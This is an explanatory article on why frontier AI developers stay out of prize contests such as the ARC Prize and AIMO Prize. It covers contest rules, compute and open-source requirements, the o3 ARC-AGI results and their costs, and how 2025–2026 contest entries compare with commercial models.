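# Why frontier AI developers stay out of prize contests, and what contest results miss

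## How AI prize contests work and what they require of entrants

An AI prize contest is a public competition that pays money for the best score, or for passing a set score, on problems the entrants have not seen. Two of the best known are the ARC Prize, which uses visual puzzles, and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, which uses competition mathematics. Small teams usually win, mostly with models that anyone can download. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train the most capable models of their time, rarely enter, but they do run their models on the same or similar problems outside the contests.

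A winning score can therefore be far below the best score any system has reached. In the 2025 ARC Prize, the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle collection used that year, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Nobody claimed the grand prize for reaching 85%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, available only through OpenAI's service, has since scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026).

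That contrast overstates the gap a little, because it compares a contest from 2025 with a model from late 2026. Contest entries have improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when the organisers released the 2026 results on December 4, four teams had passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had scored 91.25%. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the 2025 winner by more than 70 points but the 2026 winner by less than five, so much of the larger gap comes from a year of progress. The contest entries and the OpenAI model also worked under very different rules, and the contest's rules determine who can enter.

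### How a contest runs on Kaggle

Both contests run on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science competitions. Entrants submit a notebook, a file of code, along with any models and data the code needs. Kaggle then runs the notebook on its own machines against problems that the entrants never see. Everyone gets the same hardware and time limit, which was 12 hours in the 2025 ARC contest according to *ARC Prize 2025*, a web page that restates Kaggle's overview.

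Kaggle also cuts the notebook off from the internet while it runs, so the entry has to do all its work on the hardware provided. With a connection, a notebook could send the hidden problems to its owners, or pass them to a much larger computer or a person and wait for the answers.

While the contest is open, a leaderboard displays each team's best score so far. This helps entrants, but it can also lead them to inflate their scores unintentionally. Teams in the 2025 ARC contest made 15,154 submissions, about ten each. On a set of 120 puzzles, one lucky guess raises a score by 0.8 percentage points. A team that tries many small variations and keeps the one that scores best will therefore end up with a score that is partly luck and a program that suits those 120 puzzles better than any others.

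To remedy this, the organisers use a second hidden set for the final ranking. Scores can be much lower on the second set. Guillermo Barbadillo, a 2025 ARC Prize entrant, scored 11.94% in the contest standings and 6.5% in the final list of winners.

### The ARC Prize

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a family of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet devised to test whether a system can work out a new rule from very few examples. Each task presents a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new input. Here is a made-up task, much easier than the real ones, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

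```
Example 1              Example 2              Test

2 0 0      2 2 2       0 0 0      0 3 0       0 0 0
0 0 0  ->  2 0 0       0 3 0  ->  3 3 3       0 0 0  ->  ?
0 0 0      2 0 0       0 0 0      0 3 0       0 0 1
```

The rule is to extend the coloured cell along its whole row and column, so the answer has 1s down the right-hand side and along the bottom. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, a system may offer two answers for each test grid and gets credit only if one of them is right in every cell.

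The ARC-AGI-2 tasks come in four sets, whose sizes eWeek listed and whose uses *Navigating ARC-AGI*, a guide for newcomers, describes.

| Set | Tasks | Who sees the tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | about 1,000 | Everyone | Building a system |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Everyone | Checking a system at home |
| Semi-private | 120 | The organisers, and companies whose hosted models they test | Leaderboard during the contest; tests of closed models |
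| Private | 120 | The organisers | Final contest scores |

The organisers use the semi-private set to test models that run on their developers' own servers. They have to send these models the puzzles over the internet, and after that they cannot be certain that nobody has kept a copy. They therefore reserve the private set for offline use. The designers calibrated the three evaluation sets to be equally hard so that their scores are comparable.

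Entrants get little computing power. For 2025, ARC Prize doubled the previous year's allowance to a machine with four Nvidia L4 graphics processors, and valued that allowance at about $50. In a paper on their 2026 entry, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Nicky Case and Nora Danger write that a single run covers all 240 semi-private and private tasks. That works out to about 21 cents a task, close to the 20 cents the organisers reported for the 2025 winner. eWeek gave a limit of 42 cents, which matches $50 spread over 120 tasks. ARC Prize's competition page listed an efficiency of about $2.50 a task for the grand prize, which is hard to reconcile with a $50 allowance.

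The 2025 contest offered $700,000 to the teams that reached 85% on the private set, $50,000 for the top scores regardless of whether they reached 85%, and $75,000 for papers. In 2026 the ARC-AGI-2 track still offered $700,000, but the "grand prize" was now $275,000 for the best write-up of a solution, another $275,000 went to the eight highest scores, and the remaining $150,000 was a bonus for passing 85%. ARC Prize had promised the bonus to the first eligible entry, but Faisal reported that the four teams that passed 85% shared it.

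Winners must release all the code and methods they wrote themselves under a licence such as CC0 or MIT-0, which lets anyone reuse the material without giving credit. Anything they took from others must at least carry an open-source licence that allows public sharing. The organisers see the contest's purpose as paying for progress that other researchers can build on.

### When an entrant has to publish

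If a company wants a place in the ranking but not the prize money, it matters a good deal whether entrants must publish to be scored or only to be paid.

The ARC Prize's 2025 terms required teams to open-source their solutions before they received their official result on the private set. ARC Prize kept this rule for all three tracks of the 2026 contest, and on the ARC-AGI-2 track it said it would remove any prize-eligible team that did not publish. Teams can still collect semi-private scores on the public running leaderboard for months without revealing anything.

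In the 2025 contest, a company called Giotto.ai led the standings with 27.08%, more than the eventual winner scored, but was not among the winners. It may have refused to publish, or it may have done poorly on the private set. ARC Prize's lists of standings and winners don't include a reason.

The organisers were not always this strict about publishing code. ARC Prize said the big surprise of its first contest, in 2024, was how many well-funded research startups had changed their plans to work on the puzzles. Its rule changes for the next year included "stronger open source provisions". Even then, the rule varied between events. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize let teams submit closed code to a small preview contest for ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of interactive games, and asked only the prospective prizewinners to publish theirs, by August 11.

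### The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

AIMO follows the looser pattern. The trading firm XTX Markets launched it in November 2023 with a $10 million fund, aiming for a publicly shared AI model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. According to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, half the fund is a grand prize for the first AI model to perform at the standard of an IMO gold medal, and only a performance in an AIMO-approved competition counts. To receive the prize, participants must have met AIMO's rules on public sharing "by the time the prize is awarded".

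*The Progress Prize* requires teams in AIMO's smaller interim contests, called Progress Prizes, to publish their code, methodology, data and model parameters. This is more explicit than the ARC wording, which refers to code and methods. A team that trained its own model for AIMO must therefore release the model's parameters as well as describe it.

Each Progress Prize uses problems in the style of school competitions, with whole-number answers that software can check. The grand prize also requires written solutions that an expert panel can mark as it would a student's. The first Progress Prize, in 2024, used problems at intermediate high-school level, below the difficulty of the IMO. For the second, the organisers wrote 100 new problems at national olympiad level. *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (Rute, 2024) relays from the announcement that they intended these to be "AI hard", meaning that brute-force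 calculation or guesswork should not be enough to solve them.

The first contest offered $1.048 million. Up to five leading teams shared $253,952, and the rest, nearly $800,000, was reserved for the first team to solve at least 47 of 50 problems on both the public and private leaderboards. Unclaimed money rolls over. By the third contest, the reward for solving 47 had grown to $1,589,248, with about $270,000 for first place, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, a post on a mathematicians' forum by Deleted User 968128 (2025). The same post put the practical limit on model size at roughly 120 billion parameters, the size of gpt-oss-120b.

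### Why a closed model cannot compete for the prize

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes these parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model, even offline. An open-weight model is not necessarily fully open-source, since the developer may keep the training data and training code secret. The parameters of a closed model stay on the developer's servers. Customers send it questions over the internet and get back answers, unless it is an internal model, which nobody outside the company can use.

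ARC Prize entries run in Kaggle notebooks without internet access, so they cannot send puzzles to a closed model on its developer's servers. ARC Prize states this explicitly in its terms and names GPT, o3 and Claude as examples of models this excludes.

The developer itself could get around this by putting the parameters inside the notebook, but the hardware would then limit the model's size. Four L4 processors have 24 gigabytes of memory each, or 96 in total. Even at four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, that holds only about 190 billion parameters and leaves no memory for the model to work in. Developers do not usually disclose the size of their best models, but they run them on far larger machines and can let them work for far longer. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, the run cost $26,000, while the 2025 contest allowance was about $50. The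 benchmarks differ, so this ratio of 520 to 1 is only a rough guide to the difference in resources.

A developer could shrink its model to fit the contest's limits, but it would still have to release the smaller model's weights publicly to be eligible for the prize money. A closed model therefore cannot win one of these prizes and stay closed. We can't tell from the rules alone whether developers would want to enter if the rules were different.

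Frontier developers' work still enters the contests. Any AIMO team can build on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The ban on internet access applies only to the scored run, so entrants can use closed models beforehand. Case and Danger, whose puzzle solver contains no neural network, credit Anthropic's Claude models with assisting in the code and research.

### Three ways for a frontier developer to appear

Closed models cannot win the prize, so their results on contest problems come from runs outside the prize competition. How much weight such a result deserves depends on who ran the system and who set the conditions.

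A developer can make an official entry by registering a system with the organisers, who score it under rules fixed beforehand. An official entry may still be ineligible to win. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a competition for school students, has a separate track for AI models, and IOAI (2026) gives awards there only to entries that its jury can verify. A private model that the public cannot call gets a percentile and is ranked "for reference", but receives no award. This rule is less strict on closed models than the Kaggle contests are, since it denies awards only to those that the public cannot use.

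In an organiser-run test, the organisers operate the system themselves, as ARC Prize does on a large scale. Under its testing policy, the prize competition is for open-source solutions, while a separate Verified Leaderboard tests the strongest models on the semi-private set, without the competition's limits on computing power and internet access. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in an organiser-run test with the standard harness, the software that passes the model each problem and controls what it can remember between steps. Some of ARC Prize's funding comes from AI developers. It publishes a list of its donors and gives them no privileged access to the hidden sets.

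In an unofficial run, a developer tries the problems outside the contest's rules or grading and usually reports the result itself. OpenAI did this in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3. Its engineers replaced the official harness with their own, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when that grew too long. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the change tripled the score. The model also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Such a result is good evidence of what a model can do under conditions its developer chooses, but weaker evidence of how it compares with its rivals, because OpenAI picked the settings after seeing the low score and the rivals did not get the same chance.

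Outside researchers also make unofficial runs, and ARC Prize lists many of them on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The organisers verify the leaderboard's results on the semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The other scores are self-reported, on puzzles that were already public.

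## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024

In December 2024, ARC Prize announced the winners of its first contest and, two weeks later, the result of a test it had run on o3, an unreleased OpenAI model. The contest winner scored 53.5% and o3 scored 87.5%, each on 100 hidden puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the original and easiest version of the collection. This was the first large public comparison between a prize contest and a frontier system, and the two results differed in much more than model quality.

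### The 2024 contest

The contest drew 17,789 submissions from 1,430 teams. Each program had 12 hours on a single Nvidia P100 graphics processor, with no internet access. According to ARC Prize, the best score on the private set rose from 33% to 55.5% over the five months of the contest.

MindsAI, the team that scored 55.5%, won no prize because it chose not to publish its method. First place and $25,000 went to a team called the ARChitects, which scored 53.5%. The next two teams scored 40%. ARC Prize saw MindsAI's choice as evidence that paying teams to publish doesn't quite work for well-funded startups. That is plausible, since $25,000 is not much for a method that a startup hopes to build a business on. But MindsAI may not have been opposed to publishing in general. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that a team of the same name took third place and $5,000 in a 2025 contest whose winners had to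 release their code.

The strongest entries used program synthesis, test-time training, or both. In program synthesis, a language model writes many short programs for a puzzle, and the system keeps those that turn the example inputs into the example outputs. In test-time training, the system briefly retrains a language model on a puzzle's examples before answering that puzzle. ARC Prize found that the two techniques tended to solve different puzzles.

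ARC Prize also kept a public leaderboard, without prizes, that allowed closed models and up to $10,000 of spending per run, about 1,000 times the contest's computing budget. The best score, Jeremy Berman's 53.6% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was almost the same as the contest's best. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* describes Berman's system as a combination of Claude, a code interpreter and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best solutions so far and keeps the improvements.

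Commercial models did much worse without this kind of software around them. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14% and GPT-4o 5%. Before o3, a small team with one graphics processor had scored well above any frontier model that ARC Prize had tested without such software.

### The test of o3-preview

Like o1 before it, o3 is a reasoning model, which means OpenAI trained it to write out a long chain of working before it answers. ARC Prize tested an early version, now known as o3-preview, and presented the scores alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the company's launch event on December 20. ARC Prize ran the test itself on hidden puzzles, but OpenAI chose the settings.

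The model made six attempts, or samples, at each puzzle in the smaller setting and 1,024 in the larger one. The results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word.

| Samples per puzzle | Score on 100 semi-private puzzles | Score on 400 public puzzles | Tokens per semi-private puzzle | Minutes per semi-private puzzle |
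|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | 335,000 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 57 million | 13.8 |

Dividing the tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample at both settings, so the model apparently put about the same amount of work into each attempt. At the larger setting it made about 170 times as many attempts, which raised the score by 12 points.

Those 1,024 attempts then had to be reduced to a final answer. ARC Prize's later article *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* describes the usual method as a vote or some other form of consensus. Outsiders don't know exactly what OpenAI did.

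### What the test cost

Estimates of the cost have changed by a factor of ten, although the number of tokens has stayed the same. OpenAI was not selling o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to use another OpenAI model's price, and it has twice changed which model it uses.

ARC Prize initially reported a cost of $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles at six samples each and withheld the cost of the larger setting (Willison, 2024, *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*). The reported cost implies a price of about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize began basing its estimates on the price of o1-pro, a far more expensive model. This raised the six-sample estimate from $20 to $200 a puzzle (Ord, 2025) and the estimate for the larger setting from about $3,000 to about $30,000 (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 costs way, way more than you think*). In December 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price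 of o3-pro, which reversed most of the increase.

| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | about $3,000 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | about $30,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

These figures are all guesses at what a customer would have paid, not at what OpenAI spent. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle for the same work. The token counts are more reliable, and they show that the 87.5% score took an enormous amount of computing.

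### Why passing 85% did not win the grand prize

In 2024 ARC Prize offered $600,000 for a score of 85%. OpenAI's o3-preview scored higher than that, but OpenAI had not entered the contest, which had already ended. The model could not have qualified anyway, because it was closed and had not been tested on the private set. The organisers said they would keep running the competition until someone produced an efficient, open-source system that scored 85%.

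The computing limit alone would have ruled o3 out. The six-sample run would have needed to generate about 775 tokens a second to produce its 33.5 million tokens in 12 hours, and the 1,024-sample run would have needed about 132,000 a second. A single P100 could not come close to either rate with a large model.

The 87.5% run exceeded even the public leaderboard's looser limit of $10,000. The six-sample run cost less than that at the original price, so ARC Prize ranked it first on the leaderboard, but it scored below 85%. At the March 2025 price, it would have cost about $20,000 and also exceeded the limit. No contest entry passed 85% until ARC Prize's 2026 contest, which used the harder ARC-AGI-2.

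### The o3 that OpenAI sold

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the released model scored much lower than the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private set at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The medium score slightly understates the model's ability, because the model returned no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles and ARC Prize marked those wrong.

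At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 puzzles, and the rest failed or timed out. It got 82% of the 37 right, but ARC Prize refused to treat this as a score because the easy puzzles tended to come back first, so the figure would have overstated the model's ability. By June, ARC Prize had a usable result for the high setting and listed it at 60.8%, at a cost of 50 cents a puzzle.

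A customer who saw the December announcement and bought o3 would therefore have got a system that scored 27 points below the headline figure. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the two were different models. The released version also had less computing power for each answer, could take images as input, and had further training for chat and other product uses.

The training data also differed. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC's public training set, or about 300 puzzles. The company said it had not directly trained the released model on ARC, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely because the puzzles are widely available online. With so many changes at once, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed to the drop.

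The retest gives a rough lower bound on this generation of models' performance. In it, o3 scored 60.8% without direct training on the puzzles, at 50 cents per puzzle. The best score for o1 had been 32%, and the 2024 contest winner had scored 53.5%.

### Where the extra points came from

o3-preview beat the ARChitects by 22 points with six samples and by 34 with 1,024. Some of that gap could come from differences between the puzzles, since the ARChitects were scored on the private set and o3-preview on the semi-private set. ARC Prize warned at the time that the ARC-AGI-1 sets might not be equally hard for people, which makes scores on different sets hard to compare. The private set had also been in use since 2019 and had received about 10,000 submissions, so entrants may have tuned their programs to it without meaning to.

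Comparing o3-preview with Berman's system instead avoids this problem, because both ran on the semi-private set under the same $10,000 limit. The gap is still 22 points. With 100 puzzles, luck typically moves a score by four or five points, so a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance.

Computing power explains part of the gap between the contest scores and o3's. If the public leaderboard's $10,000 budget was 1,000 times the contest's, a contest run had about $10 to spend. The six-sample o3 run cost $2,680 by the latest estimate, nearly 270 times as much. But Berman could also spend far more than a contest team, and he did no better than the ARChitects. More computing had helped earlier models little, at least in the ways people had tried. Nobody has tested o3-preview on a contest-sized budget.

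The contest's methods were also more capable together than the winning score suggests. ARC Prize reported that a large ensemble of the low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private set, more than o3-preview scored on the semi-private set with six samples. The organisers did not explain how the ensemble chose between its members' answers. If it got credit whenever any member was right, 81% would be an upper limit that no real system could count on reaching.

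OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 300 ARC puzzles. One check for memorisation is whether a system does much better on public puzzles than on hidden ones. With six samples, o3-preview scored 7 points higher on the public set. The gap was 5 points for Berman's system and 15 points for another leaderboard system, by a team including MIT researchers, so o3-preview doesn't stand out. But this check can't detect a more general benefit. Practising on ARC puzzles teaches a model how the grids work and what kinds of rules to expect, which would help equally on puzzles it has never seen. ARC Prize said in December 2024 that it had not tested a version of o3 without this training, and the model released in April had also been trained on ARC puzzles.

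Training on the public ARC puzzles explains o3's lead over o1 better than it explains o3's lead over the contest entries. Entrants could train on the same puzzles, and many did. Test-time training goes further, because it adapts a model to each hidden puzzle's own examples.

The remaining explanation is the model itself. The best evidence for this is the released o3, which beat o1 by a wide margin without direct training on ARC. It's less clear what had improved. The blogger anokas argued in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* that language models often fail because the grids are large, even when the rule is simple. To test this, anokas doubled every row and column in puzzles that o1-mini could solve. The rules stayed about as hard, but o1-mini consistently failed the enlarged versions. Some of o3's gain may therefore come from keeping track of large grids more reliably,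 which is useful but different from getting better at working out new rules.

### A breakthrough, or a great deal of computing

ARC Prize had no doubt that o3-preview was a real advance. It argued in its report that earlier language models store a huge number of small procedures and retrieve whichever one fits the prompt, which fails on a puzzle whose rule is new. The scores seemed to support this, since four years of larger models had raised the ARC-AGI-1 score only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. On this view, spending more on GPT-4 would never have produced o3's result.

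According to the report, o3 could combine procedures it already had into a new one. The organisers suggested that it did this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with a second model to pick out the promising ones, but they said this was speculation. Such a search would also explain the cost, since most of the chains lead nowhere. The organisers agreed that o3 was poor value for money, and they did not think it was artificial general intelligence, because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

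In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Toby Ord urged caution about o3's results. The six-sample setting of o3 used more than 10 times as much computing as o1's low setting, and the 1,024-sample setting used more than 1,000 times as much. ARC Prize's chart made this increase look modest beside the large gain in score, because it plotted cost on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the cost by ten. Nobody had published results for the two models at the same cost, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much better o3 was.

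Ord added that you would expect brute force to make costs grow exponentially for each extra point. *Large Language Monkeys*, an earlier paper, had reported similar-looking curves from running ordinary models up to thousands of times and keeping the best answer. Ord guessed that OpenAI's models were doing better than that, and that o3 was probably better than o1 for the same money, but considered the public data weak evidence for either. Training on ARC puzzles had also raised the score by an unknown amount.

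Ord therefore does not count the jump from 32% to 88% as three months of progress. The computing cost of a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold reduction takes five years. OpenAI had paid for a level of performance that everyone else would be able to afford around 2030.

On the evidence public in January 2025, Ord was right that the comparison could not separate a better model from a bigger budget. Later results support ARC Prize. The released o3 scored nearly twice o1's best for 50 cents a puzzle, which is hard to attribute to heavy computing. The price also fell much faster than Ord expected. In December 2025, Willison quoted ARC Prize's finding that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle, an improvement of about 390 times in one year. By July 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 was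 scoring over 90% at negligible cost. Some of these savings could come from training newer models on more ARC-style puzzles, so they may overstate how much cheaper reasoning in general has become.

ARC Prize had already concluded that ARC-AGI-1 was nearly saturated. It expected o3 to score under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of compute. The released version of o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its low and medium settings, and 6.5% at high.

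## ARC-AGI-2 in 2025: the Kaggle winner and the commercial models

AI scores fell when ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. At least two untrained members of the public had solved each puzzle, but the best AI score in June was 8.6%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, according to ARC Prize's *Which AI Reasoning Model Is Best*. When the Kaggle contest closed on November 3, the best entry was ahead of every commercial model that ran without extra software, but it was well behind a month later.

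### The contest and its winner

NVARC placed first among the 1,455 teams. Its two members, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, are NVIDIA researchers who belong to the company's group of Kaggle specialists. Their system used a model with 4 billion parameters and scored 24.03% at a cost of about $0.20 a puzzle.

ARC Prize (2025) ranked the winners by their private-set scores. The table adds each team's semi-private score where it is known.

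| Team | Semi-private set | Private set | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | $25,000 |
| the ARChitects | 16.94% | 16.53% | $10,000 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | $5,000 |
| Lonnie | unknown | 6.67% | $5,000 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | $5,000 |

The four teams with two scores averaged about three points lower on the private set, which fits the leaderboard inflation described earlier.

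*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) reports a score of 27.64% for NVARC, described only as a score on hidden puzzles. It must be the semi-private score, since the private one was 24.03%. It is slightly higher than Giotto.ai's 27.08%, which led the standings. Those standings don't include NVARC, so they probably date from before its best run.

NVIDIA described 24.03% as the team's score on the public leaderboard, but ARC Prize lists it as the private score.

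### How NVARC's system worked

The contest's limits allowed about 12 minutes per puzzle on one graphics processor. According to NVIDIA, a large model that reasons at length before answering could not finish in that time. NVARC therefore did the slow reasoning beforehand, using larger models to create practice puzzles for a small, fast model.

The team's pipeline broke puzzles down into concepts and generated new puzzles in several stages, using progressively stronger open-weight models. NVARC published 103,000 of the new puzzles. It then made altered copies, for example by rotating the grids or swapping colours, which brought the total to 3.2 million. Turning every grid in the earlier row-and-column puzzle on its side gives a new puzzle with the same rule, so making such copies is an easy way to get more training puzzles.

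NVARC used this material, along with several existing collections of ARC-style puzzles, to train Qwen3 4B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The trained model reads the grids as text and writes out an answer grid directly, without explaining its reasoning. During the contest run, the system did the following for each puzzle:

1. It trained the model again on that puzzle's own examples. To save time and memory, it left the original 4 billion parameters alone and trained a much smaller set of added ones, a technique called LoRA.
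2. It searched for likely answers. As the model writes a grid, it gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. The search followed the alternatives one at a time and abandoned any partial grid whose total probability had fallen below a cut-off. With a cut-off of 10%, for example, at most ten complete grids could survive, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%.
3. It ranked the surviving grids by checking how likely the model found each one when the puzzle was rotated or reflected. A wrong answer may look plausible from one angle, but it is less likely to look plausible from all of them.

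Most of this design came from the ARChitects, who had won the 2024 contest and published their code. The ARChitects (2025) also began 2025 by improving that system, training on one puzzle at a time instead of several together and speeding up the search by guessing the next 16 to 32 tokens at once. They later replaced the model with one that fills in a whole grid over several passes, and came second to a team that still used the ARChitects' earlier approach.

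NVARC's other component was an improved version of Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters that revises a draft answer up to 16 times. On its own, the Tiny Recursive Model scored about 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper about it won ARC Prize's $50,000 first prize for papers, twice what NVARC received. ARC Prize describes NVARC's entry as a combination of the two models, but the larger one probably produced most of the score, since Nguyen and Trinh later averaged 28.96% over repeated runs on the semi-private set using only a released version of that model.

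Nguyen and Trinh's experiments also suggest that NVARC had already got most of the benefit available from synthetic puzzles. They continued training the released model on 1,920 real puzzle records, which raised its average to 31.72%. Adding as many as 95,993 synthetic puzzles of their own did not improve it further. Better synthetic puzzles might still have helped, because theirs were not much like ARC's. The output grid had the same shape as the input in 10% of their examples, compared with 70% in the public evaluation set.

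### When the commercial models overtook it

On closing day, the best commercial model without extra software was OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro at 18.3%, followed by xAI's Grok 4 at 16%. These scores appear in Wizwand's *Abstraction and Reasoning on ARC-AGI 2 (public evaluation)*. Despite the title, they seem to come from the semi-private set, because the figures for older models match those ARC Prize published for that set.

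The table shows ARC-AGI-2 scores from then until the latest contest. Here, a harness is software that calls a commercial model repeatedly and checks its answers.

| Date | System | Type | Score | Puzzle set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2025 | NVARC | Contest entry | 24.03% | Private |
| November 3, 2025 | NVARC | Contest entry | 27.64% | Semi-private |
| November 3, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Commercial model | 18.3% | Semi-private |
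| November 3, 2025 | Jeremy Berman's system | Harness | 29.4% | Semi-private |
| November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Commercial model | 31% | Semi-private |
| December 5, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Commercial model | 37.6% | Semi-private |
| December 5, 2025 | Poetiq's system, with Gemini 3 Pro | Harness | 54% | Semi-private |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Commercial model | 89.2% | Semi-private |
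| July 9, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Commercial model | 92.5% | Semi-private |
| September 2, 2026 | GPT-6 | Commercial model | 95.0% | Semi-private |
| November 17, 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Commercial model | 95.8% | Semi-private |
| December 4, 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen | Contest entry | 91.25% | Private |

The 2026 scores for commercial models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not list harnesses. Harnesses mattered less for the top score by 2026, because commercial models without one had scored far above Poetiq's 54%.

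On closing day, NVARC led GPT-5 Pro by 9 points on the semi-private set. Using NVARC's private-set score instead cuts the lead to 6 points, but GPT-5 Pro was never tested on the private set. With 120 puzzles, luck typically moves each score by about four points, so NVARC's lead was probably real. Berman's harness scored about two points higher than NVARC, a gap too small to show which was better.

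Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out 15 days later and scored 31%, less than two points above Berman's score and about three above NVARC's. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) overstated this lead by describing both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, as far ahead of the earlier harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 then beat NVARC by 10 points on the semi-private set, and ARC Prize named it the best verified commercial model when announcing the winners on December 5.

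In its article on the win, NVIDIA said the 4-billion-parameter model had outperformed "far larger, more expensive models". This was true when the contest closed, but Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 had passed the model by the time NVIDIA's researchers collected the prize.

### Poetiq's harness

Poetiq, an AI startup, scored 54% without training a new model. Poetiq's software has a commercial model write a program for a puzzle, runs the program, checks the result and asks the model to fix any mistakes (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). It repeats this process and combines the answers from several runs.

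As with program synthesis in the 2024 contest, each program can be checked against the puzzle's own examples. A program can get every example right and still fail on the test grid, which is one reason to combine several runs.

Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and the cost from $0.81 to about $30 a puzzle. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 for about $60 a puzzle, so the method was not specific to Gemini. Later in December, Poetiq reported 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 a puzzle, but on the public puzzles, which anyone can study, so that score is not directly comparable with the 54%.

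### What the cost ratios explain

Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 a puzzle, 11 times as much as NVARC, and Poetiq's harness cost about 150 times as much as NVARC. Higher spending explains part of Poetiq's lead, since its harness cost 37 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro and scored 23 points higher, but it is a poor explanation for the rest of the commercial systems' lead.

The two kinds of cost are not quite comparable. NVARC's $0.20 is a share of the value of the contest machine's time. For commercial models, ARC Prize uses the retail price, which includes any profit the developer makes. Neither figure includes training costs, and this omission favors NVARC in particular because its method did as much work as possible before the run.

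Higher spending did not reliably lead to higher scores either. In June 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro cost $7.55 a puzzle and scored 4.9%. It was 38 times as expensive as NVARC and solved about a fifth as many puzzles.

A better test is to compare models from different months at roughly the same price. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5% for $0.83 per puzzle in June. GPT-5 scored 9.9% for $0.73, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% for $0.81 in November. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 8.6% for $1.93, and Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% for $2.20 six months later. Since prices barely changed, most of the improvement must have come from the models.

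Contest-sized budgets also turned out to allow much higher scores than NVARC's. In 2026, Nguyen and Trinh tried three open-weight models on the same hardware, with the same 12-hour limit:

| Model | Semi-private score |
|---|---|
| NVARC's 4-billion-parameter model, after further training and better scheduling | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 56.67% |

The first score is an average of five runs, and the other two are the best results for their models. The 56.67% score is slightly higher than the one Poetiq's harness got a year earlier at $30 a puzzle.

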